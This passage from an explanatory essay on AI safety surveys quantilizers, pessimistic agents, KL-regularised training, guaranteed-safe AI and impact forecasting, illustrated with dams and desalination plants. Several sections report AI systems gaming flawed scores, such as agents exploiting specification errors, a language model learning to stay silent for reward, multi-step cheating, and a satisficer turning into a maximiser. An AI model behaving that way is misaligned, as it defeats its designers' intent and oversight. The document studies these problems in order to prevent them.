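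A satisficer could also accept a plan to build a maximiser and leave the work to it, as Armstrong (2011) pointed out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A reader of the post described a game show in which an agent can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. The agent wants an average of at least 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, but it gets 10 if it refuses. A satisficer accepts the 9, so it averages only 8.5. If it turns itself into a maximiser before the toss, it will refuse the offer to get 10, and so average 9.

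Other readers replied that an agent already above its target has no reason to change, but it has no reason to avoid changing either. Capping the score doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that maximises a capped score can still gain by becoming more certain that it has reached the cap, like the agent with its million paperclips. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a more radical project to find agents with no utility function.

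### Picking at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her *quantilizer* starts from a trusted probability distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a competent engineer would be to choose each one. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. If q is 1, it copies the engineer, and as q approaches 0, it comes closer to always choosing the best action the engineer might take.

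The next table applies this to the city's water supply, with invented figures. The percentages are the chances of choosing each plan.

| Plan | Score | Trusted engineers | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair leaking pipes | 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drill wells | 5 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a small dam | 7 | 15% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Build a large dam | 9 | 4.9999% | 49.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
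| Divert a neighbouring region's river | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Average score | | 4.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10 |

The engineers have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the disastrous diversion. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of choosing it and still gets most of the benefit.

The proof that it can't do worse takes only a few lines. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, where c is never negative. When the agent discards the lower-scoring actions and scales up the rest, it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then

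Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't need to know c, so the bound covers disasters nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same bound achieves a higher expected score.

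*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple, but someone who searches hard enough for the "best" one by a flawed standard may find only bad ones.

The bound gives much less protection against harm that people do routinely. In the table, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 20 times as likely as the engineers to build the large dam, so if that dam would flood a village, the village is 20 times as likely to flood. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a similar problem with five possible outputs, where the average true value is 0.31 before any optimisation. With one flawed score, optimising harder first raises the true value to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. With another, whose error lies close to what the system already tends to do, the true value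 falls from the start. Even a method that strictly limits how far the system can depart from its original behaviour ends with a true value of 0.04, while the flawed score is 0.87.

*When to use quantilization* (Ryan Carey, 2019) explains that hidden benefits also cause problems, because they can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose the score leaves out 1,000 units of good from each of half the trusted projects and 1,000 units of harm from each of the others. The average is zero, which looks safe, but the projects that score best may all be harmful. The designer can still apply the bound by counting only the harm, but the trusted average is then 500 units, and with q = 0.01 the bound is 50,000. Dams often have large effects of both kinds, since they can prevent floods and wipe out fisheries.

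Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A car got points for being far to the right, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. A hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and fell over. A pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. On the hopping task, one of them also clearly beat an agent that just imitated the human players, but on the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than the imitator. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem.

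### One decision at a time

A builder makes thousands of decisions, and an agent that quantilizes each one separately loses most of its protection. Suppose the engineers' whole sequence of decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster. With q = 0.01, each decision the agent quantilizes can multiply that chance by up to 100.

| Decisions | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
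| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 |

After three decisions, the bound allows a disaster to be certain, so it no longer guarantees anything.

This worst case can arise from ordinary choices. Suppose a road up a valley needs 20 cuttings, and engineers are equally likely to give each one a steep side, which is cheaper, or a gentle one. The hillside collapses only if all 20 are steep, which would happen about once in a million roads (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Even a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 takes the cheaper half of the options at every cutting, so it makes all 20 steep and the hillside certainly collapses.

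In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy extends quantilizing to long sequences of decisions by assuming that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. An efficient algorithm can then find the right policy. The 20 cuttings violate this assumption because each is harmless without the others, and large projects contain many such combinations.

The agent could instead quantilize whole plans, choosing once from the best hundredth of complete designs. This keeps the original bound but gives up most of the improvement. If a plan's quality is the sum of 1,000 independent decisions of similar importance, choosing from the best hundredth of options at every decision improves it about 32 times as much (√1,000) as choosing once among whole plans.

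### Trusting plans for something new

These calculations assume the trusted distribution is known. Nobody can write it down, so the usual suggestion is to learn it from people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes asking a language model to describe how a good person would do the task. For q = 0.01, the agent could draw about 100 answers and keep the best. But the model may imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for a more capable person, or drawing more answers, makes the results more useful but moves them further from the behaviour people had reason to trust.

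A model of what engineers would do has to extrapolate when nobody has built a similar project. Engineers have designed many dams, for example, but none has designed an industry that doubles every year. Checking the model's plans would also be very hard. An inspector would have to examine about three million plans and find no disasters to be 95% sure that fewer than one in a million is disastrous. The world has only about 60,000 large dams, and at least one of them, Vajont, led to a disaster.

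The range of ordinary actions also changes over time. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid handing its work to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under its trusted distribution. Such a handover would have been bizarre in 2015, but in 2026 it is not unusual for a contractor to hand planning to an AI agent.

The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers discuss AI safety, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Forethought, discussing its own proposal for risk-averse AI, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. It is easy to draw many answers from a language model and keep the best, but this gives Taylor's guarantee only if the model's answers were safe to begin with.

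### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a *mentor* instead of a known distribution. The mentor is a person, or a policy already known to be safe, and can choose an action whenever the agent requests one.

The agent keeps a set of world models, which are mathematical descriptions of how the world responds to actions, and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, and then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

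π = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true. Suppose an agent places 60% of its belief in a model that predicts a reward of 10 from a new way of pumping groundwater, and 38% in a model that predicts the method would make the ground collapse and earn only 1. Both models predict 5 from ordinary wells. An agent that maximises its average reward uses the new method. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 has to count both models, so it drills ordinary wells.

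The agent asks the mentor to choose an option when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every option has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For each true model of the world, the agent also considers a twin that makes identical predictions until some event E occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can favour the true model over its twin. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore never rules the twin out, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

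1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w)

where w is the probability the agent first gave the true model, and c_E is how probable the twin was compared with the true model. If w is 0.1 and c_E is 0.001, then β has to be 0.999999 to guarantee 99% safety. At β = 0.95, the formula gives no protection.

This approach covers harms that nobody can describe in advance, which a list of forbidden harms would miss. It assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and that the agent's models are complex enough to detect the event. It would also need far more computing power than anyone could have, because the agent has to weigh an enormous number of models.

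The agent also does not distinguish good new events from bad ones. The first bridge across a strait and the first collapse of a fishery are both unprecedented, so the mentor has to take the first step in either case. This does not prevent harms that the mentor fails to foresee. Midgley's team, acting as the mentor, would still have put CFCs into refrigerators because they did not know that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

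This may be useful when growth is fast, though. World industry using more than 40 terawatts would also be unprecedented, as would crossing each later threshold, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave each of these steps to the mentor. But the agent could still do a great deal of damage without crossing the next threshold, and a mentor who approves every step gives no protection.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But these results concern the long run, and Cohen and Hutter give no figure for how long that takes.

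### Staying close to a copy of people

Developers already use a practical method of keeping AI systems near human behaviour. They first train a language model to predict what people write, then train it further for reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence. If the new agent takes action a with probability P(a) and the original, or base, model with probability B(a), the divergence is

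KL = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / B(a))

If the base model gives an action a probability of one in 1,000, an agent that always takes that action has a divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If the base model would never take the action, the divergence is infinite, so any limit on the divergence rules the action out.

That would be excellent protection if the base model were the trusted people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a learned imitation of them protects less well. In situations unlike its training data, a careful imitation is uncertain what people would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. The agent can then take one of those actions routinely.

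The penalty for maximising the harvest may be surprisingly small. Suppose a river runs dry for the first time, and the imitation assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance to people then doing whatever maximises the harvest. The agent incurs a penalty of 6.9 when it starts doing so. Each later step fits the pattern, so the imitation assigns it a high probability and the total penalty barely grows.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitation based on every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. After an event that has never happened before, some policy achieves almost the maximum reward, and its KL divergence from the imitation depends mainly on how short a program can describe the objective and the event. "Maximise this score" is a short program, so the divergence is small. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens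 extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, the open model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and earned reward when a student, simulated by another copy, gave replies that sounded positive. With a total KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and silence counted as neutral. With a limit of 10, it did this less consistently. A limit of 10 lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. Another AI model preferred the original teacher to the one with the limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons.

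The experiment produced a silent teacher, which is very different from physical harm such as a drained aquifer, and Mixtral is now an old model. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's assumption that policies with nearly maximum reward tend to be simple. But it does show that a trained agent can exploit behaviour to which its base model assigns a low but nonzero probability. Construction on a new scale would create many situations in which people's behaviour is hard to predict.

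Cohen and colleagues again propose pessimism. The imitation considers every plausible model of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0% for blasting an unstable hillside, the imitation gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. As long as the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, an agent that acts much like this imitation acts at least as much like the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to calculate such an imitation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that comparing several trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible.

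### The price of caution

In the table of water plans, a quantilizer gives up only one point out of 10, because the disastrous plan scores only slightly higher than the large dam. It would lose much more if the best plan were a safe invention. If engineers had a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a cheap new way to desalinate seawater, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing it, because the bound limits excellent new ideas as strictly as terrible ones. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss for their method, which they expect to give "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

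In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues conclude that optimising less strongly would weaken an agent's planning in general, and they don't expect it to be worthwhile. They see more promise in limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. A person judges whether each step looks sensible, and the agent gets no reward for later results. In experiments, this has prevented some multi-step cheating by language-model agents. When an agent builds a dam, however, the person approving the steps has to do the long-term planning and recognise that the twentieth steep cutting is dangerous.

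This limitation may be more acceptable in construction than in research. Much of the benefit of automated building would come from doing ordinary work cheaply, such as laying pipes, and an agent that copies good engineers could do a lot of that work. Competition would still favour less cautious agents, as in Critch's production web scenario.

Limiting the search also doesn't limit how much an agent builds. A plan to build one cement works beside a river may be ordinary, but carrying out ten thousand such plans would have an unusual outcome.

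## Can the harm be predicted before construction begins?

Someone could calculate the combined effects of ten thousand cement works before any are built, and reject the plan if those effects are too harmful. Governments already require human builders to make similar forecasts, with mixed results. Some researchers want a much stricter test for AI systems, in which a plan goes ahead only with a mathematical proof that its harm will stay within agreed limits.

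### Forecasts for ordinary projects

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to publish a forecast of a major project's environmental effects before they approve it. Most countries now require some form of *environmental impact assessment*. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that international law also requires one when an industrial project might do significant harm across a border.

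These laws mostly require officials to consider the harm but leave them free to accept it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency can predict that a dam will wipe out a fishery and still approve it. In 2025 the court ruled that an agency reviewing a new railway need not assess the oil wells and refineries it would serve. Such a narrow review would be poorly suited to the cement works, since each may do little harm on its own. European law requires more, including assessments of cumulative effects and separate assessments of whole programmes.

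Few people check the forecasts in environmental impact assessments against what happened. In 1984 Ron Bisset checked the assessments of four British projects. He could test only 77 of their 791 predictions, and he judged 57 of those probably accurate. Paul Culhane compared 239 American forecasts with the results and reported in 1987 that fewer than 30% of the effects were clearly close to the forecast. Few forecasts were plainly wrong either, often because they were too vague to be proved wrong. In 1991 Ralf Buckley published an audit of Australian predictions that were precise enough to test. Their accuracy averaged 44% overall, 33% where the effects were worse than predicted and 53% elsewhere.

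These audits are old, and computer models of rivers and air have improved much since. But the audits covered fairly familiar kinds of project, and forecasters would have less experience to draw on for an industry that doubled every year.

### A desalination network in three parts

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee is produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. People have to trust these components, but they don't have to trust or even understand the AI that made the plan.

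Suppose an AI system plans 40 desalination plants around a shallow gulf. Each plant forces seawater through membranes, turns half of it into fresh water, and returns the rest to the sea about twice as salty as before.

The *world model*, which predicts how the desalination plants would affect their surroundings, would have to cover the currents that carry the brine, the response of seagrass and fish, the emissions from the power supply and what people do with the extra water. Some parts can be more rigorous than others. Engineers can model pumps from well-tested physics, while the currents might need a model learned from data that oceanographers then audit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give, and place a trained simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom.

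The *safety specification* states which outcomes are unacceptable. One line might read: "More than 500 metres from any outlet, the chance that the water ever becomes over 5% saltier than it would have been without the plants must stay below 1 in 10,000 for the next 50 years." This compares the gulf with a baseline, as an impact penalty does, but it also sets a limit that no reward for delivering water can override. A plan must be able to satisfy the specification fully, so that a planner gains nothing by doing more than the limit requires.

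The *verifier* checks whether the plan meets the specification according to the world model, and nobody builds the plants if the check fails. In the best case it produces a formal proof, and otherwise an upper bound on the probability of failure. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, so an untrusted AI could search for the proof and a program of a few hundred lines could check it.

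A guarantee that a plan will meet its specification is only as reliable as the world model used to prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proven to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error each year, that minimum probability is 61% over 50 years.

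### Why the model should overestimate harm

A proof about the model applies to the real gulf only if the gulf behaves in one of the ways the model covers. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to *over-approximate* the effects where feasible, which means covering everything that might plausibly happen and some things that won't.

If three plausible models of the currents predict that the water will become 2%, 3% and 6% saltier, the average is 3.7%, which is within the plan's 5% limit. A cautious world model keeps all three predictions, so the plan fails because the third exceeds the limit. The planner then has to spread the outlets further apart, build fewer plants, or pay for measurements that rule out the third model.

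People are harder to predict than currents, but Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating them the same way. The model lists the things people might do without assigning probabilities to them, and the plan has to be safe in every case. For example, farmers might use the new water to let an aquifer recover, or they might plant twice as much and pump the aquifer anyway.

The AI's own search is another reason for caution. A planner that searches a million layouts for one that passes will tend to find layouts whose harm the model underestimates.

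This kind of caution also blocks safe projects. A model that allows for every conceivable current may reject all 40 plants, and people who go without water are harmed too. A specification that counts only the effects of building omits that harm.

### Several theories and one gulf

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how cautious to be when several theories fit the evidence. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions of harm is dangerous if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the most alarming prediction is safe, but it lets any member with a far-fetched theory veto everything. Their method uses the most alarming prediction among members whose theories are still plausible.

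Here are four invented theories about the brine, with the probability that each is true after looking at the data.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of serious harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Currents disperse the brine | 60% | 0.1% |
| Brine lingers in summer | 30% | 1% |
| Brine collects on the seabed | 9% | 20% |
| Brine stops the gulf's circulation | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 3%. Bengio and colleagues instead go down the list from the most probable theory, keeping each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.05, the first three theories stay. The fourth drops out because it has a probability of only 1% and would need 5%. Their estimate is the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory, which is 20%.

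They prove that if

α < δ · P(true theory)

then the chance that the true theory ever drops out is at most δ. Here P(true theory) is the probability the system gave that theory before seeing any data. As long as the true theory stays in, the real chance of harm can't exceed the estimate. Suppose the true theory started at 10% and the designers want to be 95% sure of keeping it. Then α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. At that level the fourth theory stays in as well, and the estimate jumps to 90%. The stronger guarantee would probably stop the project.

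A less demanding version needs only the theory with the largest product of probability and harm, the third in the table. This version's bound eventually becomes valid if the data are independent samples from an unchanging world. The theorem gives no general figure for how many samples that takes, and its assumption of an unchanging world fails for a gulf with 40 new plants.

The paper tested a safety check in a small game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. The check blocked any action whose estimated risk was too high. When the parameter α was small, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the agent often caused explosions. At values in between, the method did about as well as simple averaging. Small risks also add up over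 repeated actions. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

In the game, the true theory was always one of 1,024 candidates. A model of the real world may not include the true theory, so the method would still have approved CFCs. The unsolved problems that Bengio and colleagues list also include the amount of computation needed to calculate these probabilities and the errors of any neural network that estimates them.

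### Proofs about a real sea

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about physical systems will not be possible in the near term, because mathematical proofs apply to symbols and nobody has a complete symbolic description of a sea.

His best example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs could not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

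Even a perfect model needs accurate data about starting conditions. Dickson mentions a Google project that took several years to map one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A gulf is simpler than a brain in some ways, but planners would still need to know the shape of the seabed, how much salt is already in the water and how healthy the seagrass is. The finished plants also have to match the ones in the proof. If a contractor lays an outlet pipe 200 metres short, the proof no longer applies to that plant. Dickson therefore expects that any guarantee about a physical system would need intensive, continuous inspection.

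Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that in a world model those beliefs are at least written down where people can check them. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker for side effects, because an AI can predict a project's water output very well and still predict its effects on fish poorly.

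Steve Omohundro, who helped write the proposal, also replied in the comments on Dickson's post. He argued that nobody has to verify an arbitrary system, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026. Dickson had conceded that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted the earlier work of building the model and writing the specification, and better theorem-proving doesn't resolve that doubt.

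Another commenter there pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but that it is far harder to prove that it will never break anything elsewhere, because the proof would have to include every way the rest of the world can break. Engineers might well prove that a desalination plant's pumps stay below a safe pressure, but to prove that the plant harms nothing in the gulf, they would need to list everything there that it could harm, and how. Biology makes such proofs even harder. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares one proposal for formal verification, which depends on modelling human biology, to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

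For most of the gulf, then, the method would give a cautious estimate with its assumptions written out, rather than a guarantee. For some of the machinery, it would give a proof. That would still improve on an assessment in which only a tenth of the predictions are testable.

### The UK programme turns to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple, the programme's first leader, originally wanted to show AI running physical systems under mathematical guarantees.

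The programme changed direction in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to build specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned funding call for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the priority.

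Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which will end in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. Ammann's plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, lists water treatment, construction scheduling and climate prediction among possible later uses. For scientific models, such as those of climates and ecosystems, she says researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct, so a model of a gulf could pass the check and still be wrong about the gulf.

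ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several teams are still developing the mathematical languages for world models, including ways to over-approximate a wide range of systems. New funding is going to cybersecurity. One of the programme's physical projects modelled drug companies' supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them. The programme has not yet applied all three parts to a dam or a desalination network.

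### A specification for the planet

A builder that could alter the climate needs a specification for the whole Earth. The *planetary boundaries* framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009, is probably the nearest thing to one. It covers nine processes:

- climate change
- loss of biodiversity
- clearing of land
- changes to fresh water
- nitrogen and phosphorus pollution
- synthetic substances
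- ocean acidification
- particles in the air
- thinning of the ozone layer

Most of the planetary boundaries have numerical limits. Carbon dioxide should stay below 350 parts per million, for example, and at least 75% of the original forest should remain. The scientists who set the limits were deliberately cautious. They think the danger from carbon dioxide becomes serious somewhere between 350 and 450 parts per million, and they chose the lower figure.

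The 2025 Planetary Health Check, led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, judged that people had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, most recently the one for ocean acidification. Only the ozone layer and particles in the air were still within their limits. Carbon dioxide had reached about 423 parts per million, and about 59% of the original forest was left.

An AI told to keep the Earth within all nine planetary boundaries could never get a plan approved, because the Earth is already outside seven of them. A workable rule would limit how much a plan adds to the danger. Ammann's example of such a rule is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Most single projects would add too little danger to measure, so someone would also have to set a total limit for all projects and divide it among them.

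Russell's machine for the oceans would score fairly well on the planetary boundaries framework, because it would bring acidification back within its limit and none of the nine boundaries covers the oxygen it would remove from the air. The boundary for synthetic substances might catch the catalyst, but only if someone tested it first. The framework also has no limit for waste heat, which is negligible today but would matter after several more doublings of energy use.

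Planetary averages also hide local damage. Brine could kill all the seagrass in one gulf, or a village could be flooded, without noticeably changing any global figure. In 2023 Rockström and others published a second set of limits that accounts for harm to people and is often stricter than the first. Some ecologists object to global limits for biodiversity. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that there is no good evidence for a worldwide tipping point, and that naming one could lead people to think any loss short of it is safe. This concern would be much more serious if an AI treated a limit as permission to go right up to it.

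### Could one experiment destroy the Earth?

During the Second World War, physicists had to answer this question before going ahead with the atomic bomb. Edward Teller worried that the bomb might get hot enough to start nuclear reactions in the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb.

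Three scientists wrote up the calculations in 1946, a year after the first explosion. They compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusing nitrogen nuclei with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even when they assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone expected. The losses came closest to the gains at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, where they were still about 1.6 times as large. According to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching such temperatures would also take bombs much larger than any then under consideration. The scientists still called for further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

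Similar fears arose in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people suggested that it might create a black hole, tip empty space into a lower energy state, or make a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. The laboratory's reviewers concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics firmly excluded all three.

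Physicists also had evidence that didn't depend on theory. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause the same sort of collisions naturally. They have struck the Moon countless times without destroying it.

This argument has a gap. Debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon keeps moving fast, while two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which is more likely to react with the matter around it. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* tried to close the gap with cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down, end up in new stars and destroy them, so the number of exploding stars puts an upper limit on how often this happens. This put the risk below two in a billion for each year the collider ran. According to the paper, a sufficiently contrived assumption could still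 defeat the argument. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described further ways in which the evidence could fail. He also noted that the laboratory's reviewers had since changed their position and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

Construction projects rarely have evidence as good as the cosmic-ray evidence for the safety of particle colliders. Volcanic eruptions show roughly what sulphur does in the upper atmosphere, but there is no natural precedent for an industry that doubles every year.

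### When the argument itself is wrong

A report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the risk *if its argument is sound*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster if it is. Then

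P(X) ≈ (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A more precise version of the original calculation would hardly change the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. The chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

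An argument can be wrong in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The strangelet calculation for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculation's figure of two in a billion.

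The RHIC argument had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues' method depends heavily on the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows and which they concede is the hardest part to estimate. In the example, changing it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would cut the overall risk from about one in ten million to about two in a billion. They also answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a falling pencil won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil looks just as risky,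 so the two risks cancel out. A vast industrial project does have plausible mechanisms for disaster, and the correction for flawed arguments applies to those.

A flawed world model is especially dangerous if many projects rely on it. Suppose a million projects share one model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed in a way that would cause about a hundred disasters among them. Separate models would spread the failures out, so people could learn from the first.

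Using independent arguments reduces the danger most. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's safety study did something like this when it gave three arguments that black holes made by the collider would be harmless. It argued first that they would evaporate at once. Second, it argued that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that the Earth and Sun would already have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays and yet have survived. Third, it argued that if uncharged ones were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. AI systems trained on the same data may share the same blind spots, so if ten of them agree about how a project would affect a gulf, their agreement might be little better evidence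 than one system's prediction.

Ord and colleagues also recommend assigning a second team to show that the project is dangerous, and testing the model on smaller, more common events. A good reason to build the desalination network in stages is that the first plant could serve as such a test. If the model is wrong about the salt around that plant's outlet, nobody should rely on it for the other 39.

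## How can people limit the size, speed and permanence of a project?

Building the desalination network one plant at a time would delay most of the water, so people need a reason to accept the delay. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that it is worth keeping the option of not building a project while people are still learning how much harm it would do.

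### What waiting is worth

Suppose the network is worth 20 units if people build it now and 18 if they first study the gulf for a year. The network has a 10% chance of doing 150 units of damage, and the study would reveal any such damage in time to cancel the project.

- Building now is worth 20 − (0.1 × 150) = 5.
- Studying first is worth (0.9 × 18) + (0.1 × 0) = 16.2.

Waiting loses 2 units if the network is harmless and saves 130 if it isn't, so waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of damage is above about 1.5%.

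The gain comes from what people learn. If they waited a year without studying anything, the network would be worth 18 − 15 = 3, which is less than building at once. The difference between 16.2 and 3 is the *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, write it as

V_q = V̂(0) − V*(0)

where V̂(0) is the value of building nothing yet if people expect to learn more, and V*(0) is the value if they don't. An analyst who simply subtracts the average damage compares 5 with 3 and recommends building now. Fisher and Hanemann show that ignoring the chance to learn biases the decision towards building too early.

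They also stress that irreversible projects can still be worth starting immediately. If the possible damage were 30 instead of 150, building now would be worth 17, while waiting would still be worth 16.2.

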